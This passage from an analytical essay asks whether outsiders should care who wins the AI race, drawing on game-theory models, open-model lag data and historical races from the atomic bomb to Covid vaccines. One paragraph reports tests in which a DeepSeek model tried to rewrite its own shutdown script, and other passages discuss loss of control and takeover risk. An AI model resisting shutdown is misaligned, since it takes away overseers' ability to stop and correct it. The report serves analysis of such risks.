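|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No one's capability, even their own | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | No one's capability, even their own | 0% | 60% |
| 0.5 | Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more hostility between them both increase the danger. More surprisingly, so does knowledge, because teams that know the race is close have a strong reason to cut corners. This is a concern for the AI industry because it has so many public rankings.

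The model gives payoffs only to the teams. An outsider who cares only about avoiding disaster is easy to add, because the outsider's chance of a good outcome equals the winner's level of safety. This outsider would not care which team won, but would want the leader to be well ahead and the teams not to hate each other. Even in this bleak model, the way a team wins can matter a great deal to outsiders.

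### A model of two countries

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) consider two countries that must each choose between a careful pace and a faster, riskier one. The country that gets AGI first receives a benefit, A. The other receives a smaller benefit, B, from adopting the technology later. If either country hurries, both suffer a loss, called H here, which represents dangers such as loss of control, misuse and war. If only one hurries, the careful country still comes first with probability x, which is less than half.

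Hurrying against a careful rival pays off if

**(0.5 − x)(A − B) > H**

The left side is the extra benefit a country can expect from improving its chance of coming first. In the invented example below, A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, so the left side is 16. The table gives one country's expected payoff.

| Shared cost (H) | Both are careful | It hurries alone | Its rival hurries alone | Both hurry |
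|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 66 | 34 | 50 |
| 30 | 60 | 46 | 14 | 30 |

With a cost of 10, each country does better by hurrying whatever its rival does. Both therefore hurry and get 50, when they would have got 60 if neither had hurried. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. With a cost of 30, a country gains by hurrying only if its rival hurries too. The countries then need a reliable way to check on each other more than they need different goals.

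Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until one succeeds. Caution is easier to sustain when success in each round is unlikely, because the ordinary returns from careful development then matter more. An agreement could therefore be hardest to keep when AGI seems close.

Their model assumes that one of the two countries will certainly build AGI. A forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, allows for both stopping. It finds that if losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, a 10% chance of losing control is enough to end the prisoner's dilemma. This threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, because a country deciding whether to break an agreement to stop is weighing the benefit of winning against the risk of disaster.

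The RAND model leaves out third countries, but the example can include one. Suppose a third country gets 20 whoever wins and bears the same shared cost. With a cost of 10, a race cuts each competitor's payoff from 60 to 50, a loss of one sixth, and the third country's from 20 to 10, a loss of half. With a cost of 30, the competitors' average payoff would still be positive after a race, while the third country's would be −10.

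### A model of competing firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. A firm that spends more on speed is more likely to reach AGI first. The paper finds that when the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends more on speed, and AGI becomes more likely to end in catastrophe.

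The model also has a critical number of firms, above which firms keep racing even though AGI has become a bad bet for whoever gets it. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that they do so because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose, for illustration, that AGI is worth 100 to the winner and a catastrophe means a loss of 300 for everyone. Four firms are racing, with a 30% chance of catastrophe. A fifth firm can expect −90 if it stays out. If it joins, it has a one-in-five chance of winning but raises the risk to 32%. Its expected payoff is then about −82, so it joins out of self-interest. Even a firm certain to win would now expect −28. The fifth firm's entry also lowers the expected payoff of people who can't enter the race from −90 to −96.

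Giving each firm more resources lowers the risk of catastrophe if there are fewer firms than the critical number, and raises it if there are more. AGI arrives sooner in both cases. Restricting chips could therefore backfire in an industry with only a few firms, because the firms might cut safety spending first.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) qualifies the finding about competition. In its model, each company takes into account only its own share of the danger, which shrinks as more companies join, but a new competitor does not always make the others push harder. In the calibrated cases, which had one to five companies, total risk did rise with the number of companies.

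Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors judge policies by their effect on welfare, but the firms in their model act on their own expected payoffs. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models two firms that can pause or race, likewise begins by assuming that firms lose only their own profits in a disaster. Slowing down becomes easier to sustain if the firms also count losses to society.

This omission matters for outsiders. The models explain why competitors might take risks that are bad even for themselves. But people who share the danger and have no chance of winning would want more caution than the competitors would choose, even if the competitors could trust each other completely.

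### Whether a long lead would make the winner safer

The case for indifference to who wins is strongest if control is impossible. If control is possible but takes time, only a winner with a long lead could stop to work out how to achieve it. Aschenbrenner makes this argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*. He thinks the greatest danger is a tight race through an intelligence explosion, with each side afraid to slow down. A country well ahead could "cash in" some of its lead by putting more effort into safety at the critical moment.

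Suppose the safety work needs an extra delay that is equally likely to be any length from zero to 24 months. A winner that used its whole lead for safety would have about an 8% chance of finishing in time with a two-month lead, 25% with six months, and 75% with 18 months. An outsider would then have a strong reason to prefer the winner with the longer lead, although a lead of any length would be no help if the winner refused to stop.

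MIRI thinks a delay of this kind would not be enough. It expects safe superintelligence to take far longer, and doubts that even a well-funded crash programme could tell a real solution from a fatal one. If the work needs decades, neither two months nor 18 would be enough. MIRI researcher Aaron Scher says in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that racing ahead of China would gain only a couple of months.

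Another reply is that racing uses up the time it is supposed to provide. Imagine that racing brings AGI in two years instead of four and stretches the winner's lead from six months to 12. Everyone loses two years so that the winner can gain six months at the end. Supporters of racing can answer that the last months are worth more, because researchers would have advanced models to study and AI that could do some of the safety research itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take this argument seriously, but point out that laws and international agreements also take time, and better AI can't speed them up nearly as much.

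To leave time for safety work, a lead must also be over the closest competitor. The United States is months ahead of China, but its two leading companies are about level with each other. A company that paused to work on safety could lose its place to an American rival long before a Chinese one caught up. The national lead therefore allows time for safety work only if the American companies agree to pause together or their government makes them. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would force a pause, since it has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be under control.

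A pause by the leader can also tempt those behind it to keep racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can pause or race, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the states are almost level, both tend to race. When one is well ahead and fears a catastrophe, it may pause while the other keeps going, hoping to overtake it. The pausing state's lead then protects outsiders only while it lasts. But if both states think a catastrophe would be bad enough, each prefers to pause whatever the other does.

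Daniel Kokotajlo, whose AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027*, holds a position between MIRI's and Aschenbrenner's. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he says people could probably solve the control problem with enough time, but the current path will not give them enough. He proposes a verified agreement between the United States and China to slow down. If he is right, a slower race would help outsiders far more than a different winner would, though a winner willing to stop would still be better than one that was not.

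Solving the control problem would not make outsiders safe either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that evidence against an AI takeover can make deliberate misuse more likely, because an AI that reliably obeys its owner will also obey a bad one. As safety research succeeds, it therefore matters more to outsiders who controls the AI.

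## The view that being first matters little because the technology spreads

No country dominates the world today because it had electricity first, and some people expect the same of AI. They think rivals will copy the first AGI, or build something nearly as good, before its owner can turn it into lasting power. If they are right, the chance of dominance (d) in the formula for an outsider's stake is close to 0, and an outsider would care mainly about how well it does once the technology has spread.

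### Technologies with and without a finish line

The essayist Scott Alexander makes this case in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, written before GPT-5 existed. He asks who won the race for electricity, cars or computers. A few inventors and manufacturers got rich, but each technology grew out of many small improvements, and every developed country now has all three.

Nuclear weapons are a threshold technology, meaning that a country either has them or does not. Stealth bombers are a graded technology, since America's rivals still had bombers, though theirs were easier to detect. Alexander expects AI to be graded too, so a country two years behind would have a worse AI rather than none.

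He allows one exception, a very fast intelligence explosion, in which a country six months behind might suddenly find its rival centuries ahead. He is sceptical of this because compute often limits progress.

The distinction between graded advantages and thresholds fits particular tasks better than whole technologies. A slightly less stealthy bomber is almost as good for most missions, but useless against a radar that can detect it and not the stealthier one. Likewise, a slightly less capable AI could be almost as good for most uses but useless for a few. How much an outsider should care about who is first would then depend on how important those few uses are.

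### Invention and adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give another reason to expect a short lead to matter little. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish inventing AI methods from building products with them and from adopting those products. New methods can arrive quickly, but a hospital or a bank has to rearrange its work, retrain its staff and satisfy regulators before it benefits much. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to change the economy over decades, even if the models improve fast. They also expect people to stay in control of AI.

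If this view is right, a company that reached AGI six months early would still need years to get most businesses to use it well, and its rivals would catch up in the meantime.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions were those that spread a new technology through many industries, whether or not they had invented it. Spreading it takes large numbers of ordinary engineers, and schools that can train them. For AI, this would mean that a country's workforce matters more to its future than who builds the first AGI.

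Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) applies the same idea to Britain and Canada. It recommends that they give up on building AGI and use AI in farming, shipbuilding and health care, where a model close to the best is good enough. It makes an exception for some military uses, in which a few milliseconds could matter.

These arguments are weakest when applied to AI companies. A developer can use its new model on the day it is ready, and its staff already know how to work with it. Slow adoption in hospitals would not stop a lead from growing through automated AI research. Ding's thesis also applies to an outsider only if the outsider can get the technology, which a winner might refuse to sell.

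### How followers catch up

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can stay competitive. In 2025, the gap was even wider for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu, which together spent less than a tenth as much on compute as Anthropic.

Followers can learn from publications and from knowing that something is possible. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. When OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several developers followed within months, some using several times less compute.

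Researchers also take ideas with them when they change jobs. But the leaders read the followers' papers and hire their staff too. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. A follower that learned everything about a model on the day of its release might still need three months to train its own version.

Distillation helps followers more than leaders, because a leader has no better model to learn from. Epoch AI guesses that it reduces the compute a follower needs by a factor of several, but less than ten. Small distilled models lack much of the larger model's ability. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5% on the GPQA science questions, while a model with 32 billion parameters that learned from R1 scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

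A thief could skip training by stealing a finished model. Better hardware and smaller models also make AI cheaper to run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year.

For most outsiders, open-weight releases matter more than any other way the technology spreads. A country with no developer can't distil a model or lure researchers away from OpenAI, but it can download a released model, and nobody can take the copy back. It still needs hardware to run the model. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill the memory of 18 H100 chips even if compressed to half a byte each. A university might be able to afford that many chips, but few individuals could.

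### How far behind the open models are

The average lag rose from about three months in October 2025 to the four months that Epoch AI found in May. On a test of following IKEA furniture assembly in photographs, the lag was about seven months. The choice of tests affects the measured lag here as much as it does in comparisons between countries. *How far behind are open models?* compares results from 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones.

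The lag used to be much longer. By SemiAnalysis's measure, open models caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, 16 months after its release, and with GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after its release.

Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how briefly the gap between open-weight models and the frontier can narrow. Moonshot launched it on 23 October and posted the weights 12 days later. Artificial Analysis gave it 55 on its index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on 58. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, wrote that no open-weight model had scored so well against the frontier before. In early December, after Anthropic and OpenAI had released new models, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the leaders. The article also gave Kimi a lower score than Willison had, so some of the wider gap may come from a change in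 the index.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test of coding agents. Amazon (2026), a competitor, got 63.3% when it ran the test on the same model, so Kimi's results don't come only from generous testing by its maker.

Amazon did so when it launched Ergo, its open-weight model, on 1 December. The table shows some of its comparisons, which also include Mistral's Large 4. Amazon ran most of the tests itself and wants to promote Ergo, but it was candid about how far Ergo trails the best closed models.

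| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mistral Large 4 | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work (GDPval-AA) | 86.2 | 89.0 | 86.7 | 90.8 |
| Coding, public test (DeepSWE) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 59.1 | 75.2 |
| Coding, Amazon's private test | 65.4 | 58.6 | 39.4 | 85.3 |
| Machine-learning research (FrontierML) | 24.5 | 29.6 | 12.7 | 57.5 |
| Very long tasks, Amazon's private test | 20.5 | 13.1 | 7.5 | 72.6 |

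On the first two tests, the best open model scores about the same as the best closed one. On the very long tasks, the best closed model scores more than three times as high. Large 4 does well at professional work, but on Amazon's private coding test it scores just below Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model of the previous generation. A European government that insisted on a European model would therefore give up little performance in some uses and a great deal in others.

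### When nearly as good is good enough

On Amazon's private coding test, Ergo passed 65% of tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%. Ergo cost a tenth as much, according to Amazon figures in The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). It averaged $1.41 per task, which implies about $14 for Opus. The buyer also has to pay someone to check the work and must try again after a failure, so:

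**cost per success = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / pass rate**

| Cost of checking each attempt | Ergo | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2 | $17 |
| $10 | $17 | $28 |
| $40 | $63 | $63 |
| $100 | $155 | $134 |

Ergo is the better buy if checking each attempt costs less than about $40, perhaps half an hour of a well-paid engineer's time. Where engineers earn less, checking is cheaper, which makes Ergo, the weaker model, more attractive. Many outsiders may therefore need frontier models less than American companies do. But the calculation assumes that Ergo is equally likely to succeed at every attempt, and it would probably fail some tasks every time.

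Many customers already use models that aren't the best available. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that most corporate work doesn't need the smartest model. In July, Chinese open-weight models took the top five places by usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. That ranking exaggerates their popularity because, as Epoch AI points out, most Claude users probably don't get it through OpenRouter. Anthropic's revenue suggests that many customers still think a better model is worth paying for.

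### When slightly worse may be useless

Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) says Chinese models have 90% of the capabilities of American ones. That would be enough for drafting letters, but perhaps not for a long task in which every step has to work.

A small difference in reliability per step can become a large difference in success on long tasks. Suppose one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 98%, and neither corrects its mistakes. They would complete a 10-step task 90% and 82% of the time, a 100-step task 37% and 13% of the time, and a 300-step task 5% and 0.2% of the time. Amazon's results fit this pattern, since the open models fall furthest behind on very long tasks.

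Cyber defence may have a threshold of another kind, because a defender must keep up with attackers. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models have a few months to find and fix flaws before anyone can download a model with the same abilities and remove its safeguards. A country without that access gets no head start, and an attacker with a frontier model could find flaws that the country's own AI would miss.

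Models behind the frontier can also do harm. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Open weights could therefore help attackers everywhere, while the best defensive tools stay with a few companies and their partners.

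Developers can reduce this danger by weakening a model before they release it. Moonshot says it did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by cutting the hacking material in its training data (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). But Kimi may then be weakest at security work, where defenders need the best model available.

The most important threshold could be in automated AI research. The best closed model scores almost twice as high as the best open one on FrontierML. Epoch AI warns that this advantage could widen the gap even if followers kept the same share of compute. Followers would then lose ground with each generation, a slower version of Alexander's exception, in which they lose it overnight. So far, they have stayed within a few months of the leaders.

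### If the leaders stopped releasing their best models

The published lag is the time between the leader's release of a model and the follower's release of one that matches it. If that lag is six months, and the leader uses each model privately for four months before releasing it, the follower is actually ten months behind. If the leader instead kept each model private for a year, the true gap would grow to 18 months, but the published lag might not change.

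The technology would probably spread more slowly if leaders withheld their best models, because followers learn from the models that leaders sell. Epoch AI lists such withholding among the limits on this kind of learning, known as distillation. Anthropic has done this in part by limiting access to Mythos 5.2, though it still sells a nearly identical model.

Stopping the spread completely would be expensive, because OpenAI and Anthropic need customers to help pay for their chips, and rivals can learn from any model good enough to sell. Staff would also still change jobs. But a company that thought it was close to AGI might prefer to use its chips for research, if its investors would cover the lost sales. The present lag is therefore better evidence about ordinary competition than about the months just before and after the first AGI.

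Followers might also stop sharing. On 3 December, DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate approval for offering a model online and for releasing its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The company says it remains committed to open weights, but it would not release a model that equalled the frontier in any of four risk areas, including cyberattacks and loss of control, unless its own analysis showed a sufficient margin of safety. The next day, the Chinese news site 观察者网 noticed that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, so its status is unclear (*DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源*, 2026).

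There are good reasons for such a policy. A week earlier, the safety consultancy Concordia AI had reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests run without the company's online safeguards and in 12% of tests run with them. People who download a model don't get those safeguards. If other developers adopted similar rules, most AI would continue to spread, but the most dangerous abilities would spread more slowly or not at all.

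### Treating AI as ordinary and decisive at once

Alexander accuses some people who oppose delay of wanting "to have it both ways". They say AI is just another technology when someone asks for time to make it safe, but say China would win the race when someone proposes slowing down. If AI really is like cars or electricity, a country that loses a few months can catch up. But if it is powerful enough for the winner to dominate everyone else, making it safe is even more urgent.

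The charge is fair against anyone who changes assumptions in this way, but not everyone who wants to win does so. Aschenbrenner, for example, worries about control as well as rivals. Ordinary technologies can also have winners in David Sacks's sense, whose products the rest of the world uses. A large market share is a good reason for American companies to hurry, but it gives a country that will buy its AI from abroad much less reason to care who wins.

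Someone could also believe that AI will be decisive and fairly easy to control. Alexander doubts this is realistic if progress is very fast, because developers would have no time to correct a model's faults before it became far more powerful. Anyone who holds this view has to explain how AI could improve too quickly for rivals to catch up but slowly enough for its makers to keep it under control.

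## What past technology races did to countries outside them

Nobody has built AGI, so no one can check which of these views is right. Earlier technology races are the nearest thing to evidence. The questions for each of the five cases below are whether the leader had a real rival, how long its lead lasted, and whether it mattered to other countries who won, and why or why not.

### The atomic bomb

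Many of the scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb believed they were racing Hitler. German researchers had been the first to split a heavy atom, and the scientists dreaded even a short German monopoly on the bomb. But in June 1942 Germany decided against a large programme. Its experts expected the work to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the country needed the materials and workers for other weapons. Neither Japan nor the Soviet Union had a serious programme during the war.

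The Americans did not know at first that there was no German bomb to deter, and they continued the Manhattan Project when they found out. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned after he learned this in late 1944, the only scientist to leave for that reason.

Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* dates the American nuclear monopoly from 16 July 1945 to 29 August 1949, just over four years. Within a month of its start, the United States used the bomb against Japan, which was outside the race and suffered more from its outcome than any other outsider. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* treats this as a rare case in which a brief lead was decisive, though Germany had already surrendered and historians still argue about how much the bombs contributed to Japan's surrender.

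After the war, its atomic monopoly gave the United States surprisingly little influence in negotiations. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* describes how James Byrnes, the US secretary of state, told his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, that he would "pull an atomic bomb out of my hip pocket" if the stalling went on. Molotov joked in reply and conceded nothing. The United States had few bombs at first, while the Soviet Union had a huge army in the middle of Europe. Some historians think the bomb had more influence during the Berlin blockade of 1948–49, when Soviet leaders seem to have feared it. Even then, the United States kept its place in Berlin but gained no control over Soviet policy.

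Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares the present American lead in AI to the country's four-year nuclear monopoly in the late 1940s, and calls American self-restraint in that period striking. Hitler would hardly have shown the same restraint, so it mattered enormously to outsiders that he did not have such a monopoly. The American case is good evidence that a monopolist may choose not to dominate other countries, but much weaker evidence that it would be unable to if it tried.

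The American monopoly on the atomic bomb also frightened the Soviet Union, which it was meant to impress. According to a Rising Powers Initiative summary of a book by the historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, Stalin was sure that the Americans would use the bomb against his country, and he would stop at nothing to get his own. American intelligence had expected the Soviets to need a decade to build one, but with the help of spies inside the Manhattan Project, they did it in four years.

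### How Britain lost access to a bomb it had helped to build

Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* recounts that Britain was the first state to decide to build an atomic bomb, in September 1941. British scientists thought they were ahead, so the government showed no enthusiasm when Roosevelt proposed a joint project. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had warned that whoever could enrich uranium "should be able to dictate terms to the rest of the world", and he didn't want to depend even on a friendly neighbour. A year later, Britain could not spare the steel or skilled workers for a pilot plant. The Americans had overtaken the British and saw little reason to let British scientists into their project.

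The Quebec Agreement of August 1943 solved the problem for the rest of the war. Britain and the United States pooled their work, and each promised not to use the atomic bomb without the other's consent. In 1944 Churchill and Roosevelt also agreed to continue full collaboration after the war, but Roosevelt never told his own government, and the agreement was not carried out.

In August 1946 Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act*, known as the McMahon Act. It barred the United States from sharing even industrial uses of atomic energy until "effective and enforceable safeguards" against destructive uses existed, and it made no exception for Britain. Passing on secret data could carry the death penalty. The UK Government's *What's the Context?* (2022) gives several reasons for American secrecy, including a Soviet spy scandal in Canada and the hope of using the monopoly as leverage over Moscow.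 Washington also thought that helping Britain build a bomb was not in American interests. Roitto's (2015) dissertation on British atomic policy finds that the Americans seem to have practised "atomic diplomacy" on the British as well.

In January 1947 a few British ministers secretly decided to build an atomic bomb, although the country was nearly bankrupt. The ministers in charge of spending were not at the meeting. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, argued that Britain could not accept an American monopoly.

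Britain still had some leverage because it was receiving half of the uranium shipped from the Congo, and the United States was short of it. After months of talks, Britain gave up some of its uranium and its say over the use of the bomb in return for limited technical information. This arrangement collapsed in 1950, when it emerged that Klaus Fuchs, a senior physicist in the British programme, had spied for the Soviet Union.

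Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and its first hydrogen bombs in 1957 and 1958. Full cooperation with the United States resumed only in 1958, according to the UK Government's *The History of the UK's Nuclear Weapons Programme*. By then Britain had shown it could build the weapons alone, and Soviet advances in rocketry had made the United States keener to pool efforts with its allies.

After the United States won the race to build the atomic bomb, Congress passed a law that shut Britain out of American nuclear weapons work for 12 years, even though the two countries were close allies. The Economist's *Australia locked out of Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* compared this to the US government's decision in June 2026 to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's models. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the government lifted those controls within three weeks.

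### The bargain offered to states without the bomb

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that the number of nuclear states could soon increase greatly. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons would give up pursuing them. In return, the nuclear states would help them with civilian nuclear technology and negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

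Countries without nuclear weapons have kept their side of the Non-Proliferation Treaty better than many people expected. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, note that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have. They think civilian help was an important reason why countries such as Egypt and Ukraine went without. The treaty was not the only cause, since other countries had less need of a bomb because a nuclear ally had promised to protect them. Critics add that civilian help can spread knowledge useful for weapons. The original nuclear states still have their weapons more than half a century after the treaty took effect.

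Stafford and Trager use a model to explain why a leader might share technology with a follower rather than pay it to stay out of a race. Once the follower has fallen too far behind to catch up, the leader has no reason to keep paying. The follower foresees this and refuses the deal. A single large payment doesn't work either, because the follower can take the money and race anyway. If the leader shares some of its discoveries instead, the follower can still re-enter the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to honour the deal.

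When the prize for winning is high, the leader and a follower can strike a bargain only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. A close follower would rather race, and a distant one poses too little threat for the leader to offer it a deal. This is discouraging for most outsiders, because such a bargain offers most to countries that could plausibly build the technology themselves. The poorest countries would have to rely on the leader's generosity or on rules that others had negotiated.

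### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile, 15 months before the United States successfully tested one. American intelligence agencies predicted the Soviets would soon have hundreds, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst at RAND, worked 70-hour weeks on ways to deter such an attack. He doubted he would live to collect a pension, so he didn't join RAND's generous scheme.

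In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet missiles at four, while the United States had about 40. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had boasted that his factories were turning them out "like sausages", but he had never ordered the crash programme that the Americans feared. Ellsberg later wrote that the missile gap was as illusory as the wartime race with Germany. He concluded that he and his colleagues had worked conscientiously on the wrong problem and had made the world less safe.

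Secrecy helped the mistake to survive. The American army and navy had doubted the highest estimates, but their dissent had little influence, and few people had clearance to see the figures that finally corrected the estimates. The United States also made a similar mistake about bombers. In the mid-1950s it built more than 2,500, partly because it expected hundreds of Soviet ones, but the Soviet Union built only 93 of the type that had caused the alarm. By the 1970s the United States had closed down its biological weapons programme, but the Soviet Union wrongly assumed that it was cheating on the treaty that banned such weapons, and built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

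Countries outside these races shared the danger but had little say in it. In October 1961 an American official publicly revealed how weak the Soviet missile force was, and the humiliation may have contributed to Khrushchev's decision to send missiles to Cuba the following year. Kennedy later put the odds of war during that crisis at between one in three and even.

The formula for an outsider's stake can be used to estimate how likely a rival must be to win before a race is worthwhile for the outsider. In the first invented example, the outsider's prospects were 49.5 if A won and 31.5 if B did. Suppose that racing guarantees victory for A but lowers its chance of keeping control of its AI from 0.9 to 0.85, which reduces the outsider's prospects under A to 46.75. Racing is then good for the outsider only if B would otherwise have had more than about a 15% chance of winning. A rival that isn't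 really trying may have a much smaller chance than that, however bad its victory would be.

Countries can also underestimate a rival. Some Americans expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it was working as fast as it could. In AI, Chinese companies are real competitors. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh doubts that the Chinese state is sprinting for AGI, and the missile gap is a useful warning against overestimating the state's effort.

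### The Moon landing

The Soviet Union, which had put the first satellite and the first person into orbit, also tried to land people on the Moon. It gave up only after its giant rocket had failed four times. The American Moon programme cost about 0.4% of the country's economic output in its peak year, roughly the same share as the Manhattan Project.

The United States won the race to the Moon in July 1969, and 57 years later no other country has landed anyone there. This is by far the longest lead in any of the five cases, but it made the least difference to everyone else because the prize was mostly prestige. Startup Coalition's *Trump’s Anthropic Kill Switch is the AI Wake Up Call Britain Needs* points out that the space race did not deprive Britain of everyday technology, stop its factories or prevent it from defending itself. The group lobbies for British start-ups and has an interest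 in arguing that AI is different, but it is right about the space race.

Reliable access to satellites and rockets mattered more to countries outside the space race than the Moon landing did. In the 1970s the United States agreed to launch Symphonie, a French and German communications satellite, only if its owners did not use it commercially. That condition helped persuade European governments to pay for their own rocket, Ariane. They later built the Galileo navigation system because they did not want to depend on its American equivalent, GPS, even though GPS was free to use.

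### The human genome

The race to sequence the human genome comes closest to an experiment on whether the winner matters to outsiders, because two competitors produced the same kind of knowledge at about the same time but offered it to everyone else on different terms.

The public Human Genome Project began in 1990 and planned to finish in 2005. In 1998 a new company, Celera, announced that it would sequence the genome in three years, and the public project moved its deadline forward to 2003. The public project's scientists had to post their data on an open website within 24 hours. Celera published a draft in 2001 but restricted its use by contract. Academics could use the data for non-commercial research, while anyone who wanted to sell a product based on them needed a licence. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, although they knew the public project would release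 the same genes within two years.

Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, examined what happened to the 1,682 genes that Celera had read first, about 6% of the total. A simple comparison with other genes could mislead, because the public project had targeted some medically important genes early, so Celera's genes may have been less promising to begin with. The second and third of Williams's three tests address this problem more directly.

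| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Celera's genes and 2,851 others sequenced in the same year | By 2009, 1.2 papers per gene against 2.1; 3% used in a diagnostic test against 5.4% |
| The same genes before and after they became public | About 0.11 fewer papers a year under Celera's terms, or 45% of the average for all genes |
| Celera genes that became public in 2002 and those that did so in 2003 | Knowledge of the later group stayed about a year behind |

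The raw gap in papers shrinks by more than half once Williams accounts for how much research each gene had attracted before 2001. Across all the tests, she estimates that Celera's terms reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%. In the third test, scientists were soon publishing at the same rate on both groups of genes, but they never made up the lost year.

Celera wanted customers, but its terms put people off for reasons that are not obvious. Williams suggests that a company with an idea for a genetic test would have had to describe it to Celera, which was developing tests of its own. Companies also tended to negotiate licences after they had paid for the research, when they were in a weak position to bargain. Some academics weren't sure what the contract allowed, and one wondered whether she could share the data with her own graduate students.

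The total damage was probably small. If Celera's genes were otherwise typical, a 25% loss on 6% of genes is about 1.5% of all such research, and some scientists may have worked on other genes instead. Many observers also credit Celera with speeding up the public project, which would have brought forward discoveries about every gene. Outsiders may therefore have gained from the race overall, even though they lost from Celera's terms. They would have fared much worse if only Celera had finished.

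### Covid-19 vaccines

The race for a Covid-19 vaccine had several winners. Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, before large trials had finished. In December, Britain became the first country to approve the vaccine from the American company Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech. Vaccines from Moderna, AstraZeneca and the Chinese company Sinopharm won approval in major countries within weeks.

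Despite this near tie, access to vaccines was very unequal. By the end of 2021, about three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with roughly one in ten in low-income countries. Rich countries had signed contracts for most of the early supply before anyone knew which vaccines would work. COVAX, the international scheme meant to supply poorer countries, had less money and started buying later.

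Governments then restricted vaccine exports. COVAX relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, which made the AstraZeneca vaccine under licence. When infections surged in India in spring 2021, the government held back doses for its own people, and large deliveries abroad did not resume until late that year. Restrictions also affected friendly countries. In March 2021, Italy blocked a shipment of 250,000 AstraZeneca doses to Australia.

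Some countries that had no Covid-19 vaccine of their own ready still got doses quickly. Israel vaccinated its people faster than almost any other country after it agreed to pay Pfizer a high price and share medical data with the company. Chile, which had hosted trials of a vaccine from the Chinese company Sinovac, bought large amounts of it early. That vaccine was less effective than Pfizer's, but Chile could get it when many countries had no vaccine.

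Who won did make some difference. AstraZeneca promised to sell its vaccine without profit during the pandemic and licensed it to manufacturers abroad, which made it much easier for poorer countries to buy. Even so, a country with a good contract and a factory allowed to export was better off than one that had only a friendly relationship with a winner.

### What the cases have in common

| Race | Was there a serious rival? | How long did the lead last? | Did the winner matter to outsiders? | What decided that? |
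|---|---|---|---|---|
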